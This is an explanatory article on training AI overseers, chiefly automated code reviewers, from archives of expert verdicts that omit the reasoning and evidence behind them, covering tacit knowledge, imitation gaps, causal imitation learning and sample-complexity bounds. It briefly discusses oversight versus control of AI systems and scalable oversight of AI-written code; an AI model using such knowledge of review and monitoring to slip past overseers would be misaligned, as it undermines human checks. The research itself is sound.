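# Learning to review from experts whose reasoning was not recorded

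## What an expert's judgment leaves on record

Much skilled work is reviewed before anyone relies on it. Programmers read each other's code changes, safety engineers assess arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and security staff sort reports of harmful behaviour by whether they are real and how serious they are. Companies that develop AI now train their systems to do these jobs too, and one obvious source of training material is the many judgments human experts have already made. Most records of those judgments contain only a verdict, such as "approve", "reject" or a severity score, without the reasoning that led to it. Many also lack some of the facts the expert relied on.

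Suppose a reviewer at a payments company reads a change to a function that transfers money between accounts. The new lines do not check the amount, so the function would accept a negative or absurdly large figure. Before objecting, the reviewer opens the file that calls the function and finds that the code there already checks the amount. The reviewer approves the change without comment. The record contains only the change and the word "approved", with no mention of the reviewer's concern about the amount, the second file, or the check that resolved the concern.

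Anyone who reads that record later could explain the approval in several ways. The reviewer may have checked the caller, trusted the author, believed that functions of this kind never need a check, or been in a hurry. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI agents that learn from professionals, calls the general problem of recovering a professional's method from observed behaviour ill-posed, because many different models of how the professional works fit any finite set of observations.

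### Overseers, and why laboratories train them

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether another's work is correct, safe or acceptable. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control. In their usage, control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, while oversight often detects failures and prompts someone to correct them. A code reviewer who can block a change does some of each. They argue that oversight needs, above all, the ability to detect failures, which requires an adequate understanding of the thing under review. They also argue, importantly for training, that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips but not for a lack of the understanding that a given type of failure demands.

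The case for training AI overseers rests mostly on the volume of work to be checked. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an automated code reviewer because AI systems were producing more code than people could check thoroughly, with a growing risk of severe bugs, accidental or deliberate. The reviewer runs on every internal pull request (a proposed change that awaits approval), and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz called the underlying aim "scalable oversight", meaning that people's ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

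The other motive is the difficulty of evaluating some AI outputs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code from ChatGPT. People with its help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and OpenAI presented the work as a step towards evaluating outputs that people struggle to rate unaided.

### Learning from demonstrations

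A demonstration is a recorded case of an expert doing the task: here, the item under review together with the expert's judgment of it. Call the item $x$ and the verdict $y$. An archive of $N$ past reviews is then a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$. A model reads $x$ and assigns a probability to each possible verdict, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the average penalty

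$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If the model gives "approved" a probability of 0.9 on the money-transfer change, the penalty for that case is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. The penalty depends only on this probability, so a model that reasons about callers and a model that has only learned that short changes usually pass incur the same penalty if they assign the same probability.

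The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives this method its usual name, behavioural cloning, and states two assumptions behind it, that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action in any state. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), a paper on controlling physical systems, builds on a similar premise, that a compatible history of observations "identifies the expert's next action". That may be reasonable where the sensors capture most of what the operator responds to. The premise fails for the money-transfer review, where the same change should be approved if the caller checks the amount and rejected if it does not. A model that sees only the change can at best learn how often similar-looking changes are approved.

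In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a notation for what such archives lack. They study human ratings, for instance of short stories. A complete demonstration would be $(x, t, y)$, where $x$ is the item, $t$ is the rater's thinking and $y$ is the rating, but the stored one is only $(x, y)$. They attribute the missing $t$ to the fact that writing out one's reasoning takes far longer than giving a label, and to the difficulty of putting that reasoning into words at all.

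### Tacit knowledge

That difficulty is older than machine learning. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that an expert uses but cannot fully put into words, and the idea comes mostly from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of how she does it.

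Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to a whole, such as a face, and rely on its particulars, such as the set of the eyes, to recognise it. We can say what we attend to, but often not what we rely on, and we perform worse if we shift our full attention to the particulars, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball. Polanyi extended the account from bodily skills to expert judgment. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a book, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi applied the account to checking as well as discovery, arguing that science has no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution to a problem.

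Polanyi allowed that people can make tacit knowledge partly explicit by turning their attention to the particulars, and gave motion studies of skilled movement as an example. The reviewer of the money-transfer change could easily say that the caller checks the amount, but might find it much harder to say why they looked at the caller for those few lines and not for a hundred others that morning.

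Builders of expert systems, which were prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, ran into the problem. Their programs relied on knowledge that engineers drew out of specialists and often wrote down as if-then rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring that knowledge among the field's important problems. Specialists could decide a case far more easily than they could state rules that covered the next one, and engineers came to call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

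Learning from demonstrations seems to avoid the bottleneck, since nobody has to state a rule. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi describes an apprentice who learns the rules of an art by watching and copying a master, including rules the master does not explicitly know. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this idea some support in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered human judgments from seven fields, including maintainers' decisions to merge pull requests, and compared a model trained on the full texts with models that saw only scores on explicit criteria, such as whether a change breaks a passing test or whether its message explains what changed and why. In coding tasks, the explicit criteria missed between 8% and 28% of the predictive signal that the full-text model found.

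Spangher and colleagues tested several rival explanations, including badly worded criteria and criteria they had missed, but they do not call the gap tacit knowledge. The gap also reflects how well a model predicts people's choices, and people sometimes choose badly, as when maintainers merge bad code. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that verdicts teach a learner nothing beyond what written rules could.

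But Polanyi's apprentice has one large advantage over a model that learns from an archive, because the apprentice watches the master work. Someone sitting beside the reviewer would have seen the second file open.

### Missing evidence and missing steps

The money-transfer record is missing both evidence and reasoning steps. Missing evidence is any fact the expert consulted that the learner cannot see, in this case the caller's code. Missing steps are unrecorded inferences the expert drew from facts the learner can see. Here, the change shows that the new lines don't check the amount. The reviewer inferred, without writing it down, that this is dangerous in a transfer function, and a learner could work that out too.

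One can tell the two apart by giving another competent reviewer exactly what the learner gets, and unlimited time. If that person can work out the right verdict, the record lacks only steps. With the change alone, the second reviewer would need to know what the caller does and have no way to find out. With both files, the reviewer could reach the verdict in a few minutes, but would still have to take some steps, such as checking whether this is the only caller. The original reviewer may or may not have checked that.

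A more capable model or more examples may fill in missing steps, but neither can supply the contents of a file that the model has never seen. A rationale (reasons for the verdict) written from the change alone would be limited to reasons found in the change, when the real reason for the approval lay elsewhere. Manheim and Homewood's remark about further review applies here: ten more reviewers with the same partial view would all be stuck at the same place.

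The evidence behind an expert's comment is sometimes missing from the record. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, drew 383 examples at random from a widely used training set that pairs code changes with reviewers' comments. Two researchers judged whether a model that saw only the change could reasonably produce the comment as useful feedback, and they rejected 184 of the pairs (48%). Most of the rejected comments were questions, remarks or unclear statements, which is a different problem from missing evidence. But 61 of them, about one in six of the whole sample, depended on information outside the displayed change, such as code elsewhere in the same file. The paper argues that a model trained on pairs like these learns "to guess a review". The researchers could tell that information was missing because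 each comment mentioned or implied it. An approval without a comment gives no such indication, so the equivalent rate for approvals is unknown.

Access to the evidence helps a reviewer when that evidence still exists. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the change made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Because the reviewer gained both abilities at once, the comparison does not isolate the value of reading other files, but the result closely fits the money-transfer case.

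Some of the evidence experts use is never recorded. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical plant that had moved its monitoring into a central control room. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, but the control room's instruments detected neither. Shaw calls the traces that such knowledge does leave in accessible records its "digital shadow". A company can retrieve the caller's file years later if it kept the version the reviewer saw, but there is no record of what the operators smelled or heard.

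### Five questions to ask of a record

How much a learner can get from an archive of expert judgments depends on how far the archive answers five questions.

1. What did the expert examine? The money-transfer record answers only in part, because it includes the change and omits the caller. A log of the files the reviewer opened would close most of this gap, without any effort from the reviewer.

2. Which alternatives did the expert consider? The reviewer might have thought about asking for a second check inside the function and decided against it. An approval that follows a considered objection tells a learner that this objection fails here. An approval from someone who never thought of it tells the learner much less, and the two look identical in the archive.

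3. Why did the verdict follow? "The caller checks the amount" and "the author is reliable" both lead to approval today. They lead to different verdicts on the next change, if the same author writes a caller with no check.

4. How sure was the expert? "Approved" covers near-certainty and a shrug. Shaw proposes that engineers store claims about software as sets of four items: an attribute, its value, the credibility of that value, and its provenance, meaning where it came from. In that form, the reviewer's finding might be: amount checked before transfer; yes; high confidence; read in the calling file. An entry that short would answer most of the first question too.

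5. Did the verdict later prove right? This is the only one of the five that the expert could not have answered at the time. A well-reasoned approval can let a bug through, and a careless one can turn out fine. Even a clean history after the change is weak evidence, since perhaps nobody ever tried to transfer a negative amount.

Partial answers to the fifth question can still be useful. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) labels review comments by whether developers acted on them. To test whether a model can learn from these labels, the project trained a small open coding model on the real labels and again with the labels swapped. Training on the real labels raised F1, a measure that combines how many genuine problems a reviewer catches with how few false ones it raises, by 6 to 9 percentage points over training on the swapped ones. A model can therefore learn something from the labels, but they record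 only what developers did about a comment, and developers sometimes accept bad advice and ignore good advice. The labels also don't cover silent approvals, since those leave no comment to label.

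## When the expert used evidence the learner cannot see

More examples cannot make up for missing evidence. In the money-transfer review, suppose that half of all callers check the amount, that the reviewer approves a change if its caller does and rejects it otherwise, and that nothing in the change gives any hint of which kind of caller it has. After studying a million such verdicts, a learner will know the approval rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But it will still be right about new changes only half the time, whether it always approves, always rejects or picks at random.

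A large enough model could memorise the archive and score perfectly on the old verdicts, but it would still be right only 50% of the time on new ones. If instead 80% of callers check the amount, a learner that approves everything is right 80% of the time, but all its mistakes are unsafe changes it let through.

Real changes often contain hints about the evidence the learner cannot see. Suppose half of the changes are in a folder where 90% of callers check the amount, and the rest are in a folder where 10% do. A learner that goes by the folder reaches 90% accuracy, but it has learned a fact about folders and will start to fail when someone reorganises the code.

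Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. An imitator that minimises the usual training penalty as far as possible ends up with the average of the expert's behaviour over all the cases that look the same to it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, use this to split the learner's loss into two parts:

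$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(T_S \,\|\, \bar{T}_X)}_{\text{observation residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{T}_X \,\|\, p_X)}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

$T_S$ is the expert's distribution over verdicts in case $S$, $\bar{T}_X$ is the average of those distributions over all cases that share the learner's view $X$, and $p_X$ is the learner's prediction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. In the money-transfer example, the reviewer is certain each time but the average is 50/50, so the residual is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per case. More verdicts reduce only the fitting error (sample complexity describes how quickly). Showing the learner the caller's code reduces the residual to zero.

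The same limit applies when language models learn from better-informed copies of themselves. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small teacher model that could see a reference solution rescued 77% of failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student, which could not see one. The student can at best match the teacher's average over all the reference solutions the teacher might have seen.

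### When imitation works despite hidden facts

Some hidden facts do no damage, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for telling which. The test starts from a causal diagram, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The diagram for the money transfer needs only three variables. The action $X$ is the verdict, the reward $Y$ is whether the verdict was right, and $L$ is whether the caller checks the amount. $L$ influences $X$ because the reviewer acts on it, and $Y$ because it determines which verdict is right. Both $L$ and $Y$ are latent, meaning that the record does not contain them.

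A policy assigns a probability to each action given some inputs, and the policy space is the set of policies that use only inputs the learner has. The expert's performance is imitable if the recorded data are enough to find a policy in that space that produces the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every world that fits the diagram.

The test is called the π-backdoor criterion. It starts by deleting the arrows that leave the action. Any path that still connects the action to the reward, whichever way its arrows point, reflects something other than the action's own effect. The next step is to look for a set of the learner's inputs, possibly empty, that blocks all of these paths. An input normally blocks any path it lies on. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point to. A collider blocks the path as long as the learner ignores it and everything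 downstream of it, but can open the path if the learner uses it. If some set blocks every path, the learner can match the expert by copying how often the expert takes each action for each value of those inputs. Otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to match.

The money-transfer review fails because the path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ stays open, and the learner can't observe $L$, the only variable on it. The paper's example uses drone footage of motorway traffic. Drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead, which isn't visible from above. In a simple version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1, and a learner that copies the recorded behaviour perfectly scores 0.5.

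If the hidden fact influences the expert but doesn't affect the reward, imitation works. Suppose a reviewer asks for optional tidying on quiet days and skips it on busy ones, and both verdicts are equally acceptable. The learner doesn't know which days were busy, but it will do just as well if it asks for tidying as often as the reviewer does overall.

Extra inputs can even make imitation worse. In one experiment, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim changed the motorway example so that the tail light no longer affected the reward directly, and let the learner also see a car on the left. That car's braking depended on both the tail light and the weather, which made it a collider, and the weather also affected the reward. A learner that used only the speed of the car in front matched the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0018. A learner that also used the left-hand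 car's braking was off by 0.2937. So a learner does not necessarily improve with every extra column in the database. Ordinary behavioural cloning does pass the test when the learner has everything the expert used and no other hidden factor influenced the expert's choice.

A learner can sometimes manage without the expert's evidence if it has a substitute. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who looks ahead and listens for horns from cars behind and to the side, but the recordings have no sound. Three variables, $F$, $B$ and $S$, describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and the driver's action copies the horn. The reward is 1 when the action is correct for the traffic, and the driver always receives it.

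A learner with front, rear and side cameras also scores 1, because it can work out the horn from the three views. Without the side cameras, every policy scores 0.5, because the correct action flips with $S$ whatever the other two cameras show, and $S$ is a coin toss. Similarly, a code reviewer in training may not need the caller's file if another source settles the question, such as a test that tries to send a negative amount through the caller.

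That paper mainly extends the criterion to several decisions in a row. Checking each decision separately can give the wrong answer, because an early guess can spoil later steps and a later step can sometimes make up for an early mistake. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, have since adapted the approach to longer and more complex control tasks. But all of this work requires someone to supply the causal diagram, as Kumor and colleagues acknowledge. For a review archive, that means knowing what kinds of evidence the reviewers relied on, which the archive often omits.

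### Testing an archive for missing evidence

An archive that includes outcomes can be checked for missing evidence without a diagram. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine recorded patient characteristics but leaves out some things a doctor might ask about, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

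The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and checked how swapping their decisions (admit or discharge) would change the number of errors. If the doctors had relied only on those characteristics, a swap should have been as likely to fix an error as to cause one. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only 2 would have removed any. The doctors must have been using other information, which no algorithm trained on the nine characteristics could fully capture.

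The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time overall. A simple cut-off on the risk score could reach 79% accuracy, though it missed many more of the patients who needed hospital care. So a model that outperforms the experts in an archive may still lack some of their evidence.

The test would be harder to run for code review. Identical changes are rare, and Alur and colleagues say their method does not scale naturally to inputs with many dimensions. They do allow matching cases on a model's own prediction instead, then checking whether the human verdict adds anything. But a positive result could then mean either that the model lacks the evidence or that it has the evidence and failed to take a step the reviewer took. The method also assumes that verdicts don't affect outcomes, but rejecting a change prevents it from causing a bug.

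### Experts who already know do not look

In the original money-transfer story, the reviewer opened the second file. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrote that file last week, remembers the check, and approves the change at once. A complete log of their screen would contain only the change and the approval, and a learner that copied them would learn to approve changes without looking for the check.

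Weihs and colleagues use the term imitation gap for the difference between what the expert does and what the best imitator does. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) focuses on cases where the learner needs to gather information and the expert never shows how. In its main example, there are two doors, one leading to gold (a reward of 10) and the other to a tiger (a reward of −100). Anyone can listen at the doors before choosing, for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it, so the demonstrations contain no listening, and the expert seems to the learner to pick doors at random. Copying that earns $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -45$ on average, whereas an agent that listens first earns 9, assuming that listening always works and ignoring a discount for delay.

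Dai and colleagues found the same thing in current models that answer questions about images. In the training methods they examined, a teacher model is given an enlarged crop of the part that holds the answer, and a student learns to match the teacher's answers from the whole image. The relevant part takes up about 1% of the student's image and 68% of the teacher's. The student used its zoom tool on every question before this training, but four published versions of the trained student used it on between 7% and 59% of questions. They also answered "yes" to false claims about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than before. An ideal imitator would at least be uncertain when it couldn't see the evidence, but these students learned to answer with their teacher's confidence.

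Vuorio and colleagues propose a remedy with three phases. First, the learner infers from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, allowing for the expert knowing something it does not. In the example, it works out that gold is good and tigers are bad. Next, the designers add a prior, a belief fixed in advance, about how large a penalty exploring carries. The learner can't estimate this penalty from the demonstrations because they contain no exploring. Finally, the learner plans whatever behaviour does best on average given its uncertainty, which may well include listening first.

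Vuorio and colleagues state that the problem would have no solution without that prior, and their results depend on its value. When they made exploring look nearly as good as finding the gold, the agent listened more and found the gold more often, but when they made the two look equally good, it listened forever. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and does not depend on the hidden fact, that the learner can practise in a simulator, and that the designers know which situations are safe to explore. Some of this is easy to arrange in code review, where opening a file is harmless and quick and a copy of the repository could serve as the simulator. Inferring what reviewers care about from their verdicts alone is likely to be harder.

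### Noise is a different problem

Experts also make slips, and more data can help with those. If a reviewer clicks the wrong button 10% of the time at random, 1,000 reviews with a safe caller will still contain about 900 approvals, and a learner that can see the caller will learn to approve.

Noise is harder to deal with when it affects the recorded situation as well as the recorded action. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate it from facts the expert acts on, using airline tickets as an example. Pricing experts set a profit margin with seasonal demand and upcoming events in mind, none of which is in the data. Operating costs then shift the final price, and the experts didn't know those costs when they set the margin. The recorded action at time $t$ is

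$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert knows (demand), and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody saw at the time (costs).

To recover the expert's private facts, the learner needs a history that reveals them, as when past prices reflect the season. To remove the noise, it needs an instrument, which is a recorded variable that is related to the current situation but not to the current noise, and that affects the action only through the situation. Shao and colleagues use older history as the instrument, which works if the noise adds to the action and dies out within a known number of steps. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a proposed instrument is valid.

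In simulated ticket pricing, the method that both removed the noise and used history came closest to the expert. A method that only removed the noise did worse, and one that used history without removing the noise did little better than random. But Shao and colleagues' bound on the learner's shortfall has two terms. One is for learning error, which more data can shrink. The other is for whatever can't be learned from the history about the expert's private facts, and more data doesn't reduce it. Most code reviews come with little history of this kind, and the old reviews of a function may not mention its callers.

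### Which repairs work

The most direct fix is to record what the expert consulted, including the contents of each file at the time, though a log will miss whatever the expert already knew. The log supplies evidence for training, but the learner will need the same kind of evidence when it reviews new work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, borrows a rule of thumb from robotics that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives once deployed, and harmful otherwise.

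Giving the learner the same access as the expert is the better fix, provided that the learner also learns to use it. Dai and colleagues got this to work by rewarding their student for zooming in on the recorded location of the evidence, and by training it to zoom on questions it tended to get wrong otherwise. The student then zoomed on 87% of questions, and on one benchmark it was as accurate with the views it chose (69.6%) as with the correct view supplied (69.5%). It still said "yes" to false claims more often than the original model, but the increase was smaller than for the other students. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of correct zooming, the student got worse at finding the evidence, and more than half of its correct answers after zooming came from views that had missed the evidence. In code review, a log of the files a reviewer opened could similarly show the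 learner where it should have looked.

Sometimes the learner can't be given the evidence the expert used, such as the smells and sounds that operators noticed in Shaw's chemical plant. One option is to change the demonstrations. *RAIL* (2026) does this in simulation by training the teacher to behave in ways that a student with a narrower view can follow. Human experts could similarly review cases using only the tools and files the learner will have. They might make more mistakes, but they would have to show how to look things up.

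The remaining repair is to let the learner query the expert, but the answers must add new information. More verdicts on the bare change would leave the learner at 50%. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show why new information is needed in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Their learner chooses repeatedly among five options, one of which is correct, and gets imperfect feedback after each choice. The expert knows the correct option from the start. Learners that trained by interacting eventually matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Learners that trained only on recordings sometimes chose an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps, because they treated their own first guess as if the expert had made it. When the feedback was wrong exactly half the time, and so carried no information, no method worked.

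In the money-transfer case, the useful question to ask the reviewer is what they knew about the caller. The answer settles that case, even if the reviewer approved the transfer from memory and left nothing to log. But the next case may involve a different caller, so the learner would have to ask again, and Shao and colleagues point out that in many fields no expert is available to keep answering. A learner that can open files gets more from the answer, because it also learns to look up the caller in later cases.

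## How many more examples verdicts alone require

Suppose the learner can now see everything the reviewer looked at in the money-transfer review, including both files, but not the reviewer's reasoning steps. More verdicts do help in this case, because each one can rule out some wrong ideas about how the reviewer decides. Learning theory gives estimates of how many verdicts the learner needs, and how many fewer examples it would need if it also saw the steps.

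The sample complexity of a task is the smallest number of training examples that guarantees a given accuracy with a given confidence. With verdicts only, each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an item and its verdict. With full steps, each example also includes a reasoning trace $t$, a record of every step that led to the verdict. In both cases, the learner is tested only on whether it predicts the correct verdict for a new item.

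### Catching a wrong rule

Suppose the reviewer's rule is to open the file of every caller and approve the change if they all check the amount. A lazier rule is to open only the first caller's file. The two rules give different verdicts only when the first caller checks the amount and a later one doesn't, which might happen in 1% of changes. A learner given only verdicts would then need about a hundred reviews, on average, to get one that distinguishes the rules. But the steps differ whenever there is more than one caller. If 39% of changes have more than one, a learner that is also given the steps can usually reject the lazy rule within two or three reviews.

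Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a measure. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a model's step-by-step reasoning.) Call the expert's rule $h^*$ and any candidate rule $h$. The measure looks at every candidate whose verdicts are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of items, and finds the one that is hardest to tell from the expert's:

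$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h:\ \mathrm{error}(h) > \varepsilon} \Big(-\ln \Pr\big[h \text{ matches } h^* \text{ in both steps and verdict}\big]\Big)$$

The lazy rule gives the same verdict as the reviewer's rule on 61% of changes, and $-\ln 0.61$ is about 0.5. If no other bad rule is harder to catch, the measure is about 0.5.

The measure is never smaller than $\varepsilon$. If the steps are unrelated to the verdict, as when a reviewer pastes the same stock phrase under every decision, they add no information to the verdicts. If a single trace reveals the whole rule, the measure is infinite and one example is enough.

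For a finite set $H$ of candidate rules that includes the expert's, Altabaa and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples are enough to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ or less with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner only has to pick any rule that reproduces every recorded step and verdict.

The proof bounds the chance that any bad rule matches all $m$ examples. A bad rule matches one random example with probability at most $e^{-I}$, so it matches all $m$ with probability at most $e^{-mI}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so this chance is at most $|H|e^{-mI}$. Setting that bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. For verdicts alone, the same argument works with $\varepsilon$ in place of $I$, because a rule that is wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of items matches a random verdict with probability below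 $1-\varepsilon$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon}$.

### 993 examples or 20

Suppose ten independent yes-or-no choices about how to review give 1,024 candidate rules. The target is an error of 1% with 95% confidence, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The numerator is $\ln 1024 + \ln 20$, or about 9.93. From verdicts alone, the learner needs $9.93/0.01$, or about 993 examples. With full steps and a measure of 0.5, it needs about 20. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since it comes from the invented figures about callers.

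Both numbers are upper bounds. A luckier or cleverer learner might need fewer examples, but it would still need many verdicts. With fewer than about 300 verdicts, a candidate that is wrong on just over 1% of items has more than a 5% chance of fitting all of them. With steps and a measure of 0.5, the corresponding number is six, so the ratio is still about fifty to one.

A company with a large archive may already have 993 verdicts of the right kind, so it would not need to collect new ones. Even if it did, 20 full examples would take more of an expert's time than 993 new verdicts if writing out the steps takes more than fifty times as long as giving a verdict. Recorded steps save more examples when the error target is stricter. At an error of 0.1%, the learner needs about 9,900 verdicts, but 20 full examples are still enough if the measure stays at 0.5. Steps also save more examples in total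 when there are more candidate rules. With $2^{10{,}000}$ candidates and the original error target, the learner needs about 693,000 verdicts or 14,000 full examples.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the prediction on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and accept the string if they finish in a particular state. Acceptance or rejection corresponds to the verdict, and the sequence of states corresponds to the steps. The researchers drew a target machine at random, and each learner picked at random among all the machines that fitted its examples. For strings of ten symbols, the measure was about 600 times the smallest error a wrong machine could make. Across 500 trials, learners that saw the states needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples than learners that saw only the verdicts.

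The advantage was much smaller in the other simulation, where a rule computed each new bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight and ran for 16 steps. The theory predicted a sixfold reduction in examples, and the learners achieved about a fivefold one. The measure predicted the gain fairly well in both simulations, but the gain depends heavily on the task.

In the automata task, the steps were more valuable for longer strings because each trace covered more of the machine. The researchers also revealed only the first part of each trace and found that the early states contained most of the information. This is mildly encouraging for anyone with partial records, but those partial traces were exact and always started at the beginning, whereas a reviewer might record only the last thing they checked.

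### When the reasoning gets longer

Some reviews take three steps and others take hundreds. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard framework for studying the effect of the number of steps. In this framework, the expert produces each step by applying the same fixed rule to the item and the steps so far. The expert does this $T$ times, and the last step is the verdict. A language model generates text in a similar way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

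For a finite set of rules, the bound does not depend on the length of the reasoning. The 1,024 candidates need at most 993 verdicts whether the reasoning has ten steps or a thousand. Length does matter for infinite sets of rules. Theorists describe the richness of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

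For such sets, Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of verdicts needed grows at most in proportion to $T$, and that some sets do require proportional growth. For any VC dimension $D$ and length $T$, there is a set of rules and a distribution of items for which fewer than $DT/2$ verdicts can leave any learner wrong at least a quarter of the time, with probability at least 0.8. If $D$ is 10 and the reasoning takes 100 steps, $DT/2$ is 500 verdicts. When the learner sees the steps, the number of examples it needs grows at most with the logarithm of $T$. Longer reasoning has more places to go wrong, but each trace also shows the same rule applied $T$ times.

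Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the logarithm by showing that if the VC dimension is finite, the number of full examples needed has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the reasoning. They also showed that the number needed with verdicts alone can grow at practically any rate between none and linear, including with the square root of $T$. For some tasks, then, a hundred hidden steps require hardly more examples than one. However, they proved that no measure like the VC dimension can be used to identify, in general, which sets of rules avoid linear growth.

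*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies learners that get feedback after every case. It shows under what conditions seeing all the reasoning steps keeps the number of mistakes from growing with the length of the reasoning.

Hanneke and colleagues' bound still contains an extra factor that can be very large for some sets of rules. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removes this factor and proves that learning to reproduce entire traces takes no more examples than learning a single step, up to a constant factor. Li's method is impractical because it must consider every trace the candidate rules could generate for each new item. When each step is a yes or a no, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same rate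 with a much simpler method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the examples and let them vote on each step. Only the number of predictors grows with $T$, and it grows logarithmically.

Seeing the steps can also reduce computation. Even when verdicts contain enough information to identify the right rule, finding it from them may be computationally infeasible. Joshi and colleagues prove this for rules that repeatedly threshold a weighted sum, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A learner that sees the steps can find such a rule efficiently. For a company that has plenty of verdicts, this may be a bigger advantage than needing fewer examples.

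### When recorded steps do harm

So far, the extra steps could never hurt, because some candidate rule reproduced both the expert's verdicts and the recorded steps. *CoT Information* gives a counterexample without that assumption, in which one candidate rule gets every verdict right but no candidate ever reproduces the recorded steps. A learner that counts an example as correct only when both the steps and the verdict match will score every rule zero. It then has no reason to prefer the rule with perfect verdicts, and may choose a very inaccurate one. If it had ignored the steps, it could have learned from the verdicts at the usual rate.

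Rationales that did not produce the verdict can seriously mislead a learner. For example, a reviewer might approve a change because they trust the author, but write "the caller checks the amount" because that sounds more professional. The reviewer then approves another change by the same author with the same comment, although its caller has no check. A learner that treats the comments as steps toward the verdict will look for a rule that finds checks in callers, but no sensible rule of that kind will find one in the second change. From the verdicts alone, the learner could at least have discovered that this author's changes always pass, which describes the reviewer accurately but is a poor lesson for an overseer.

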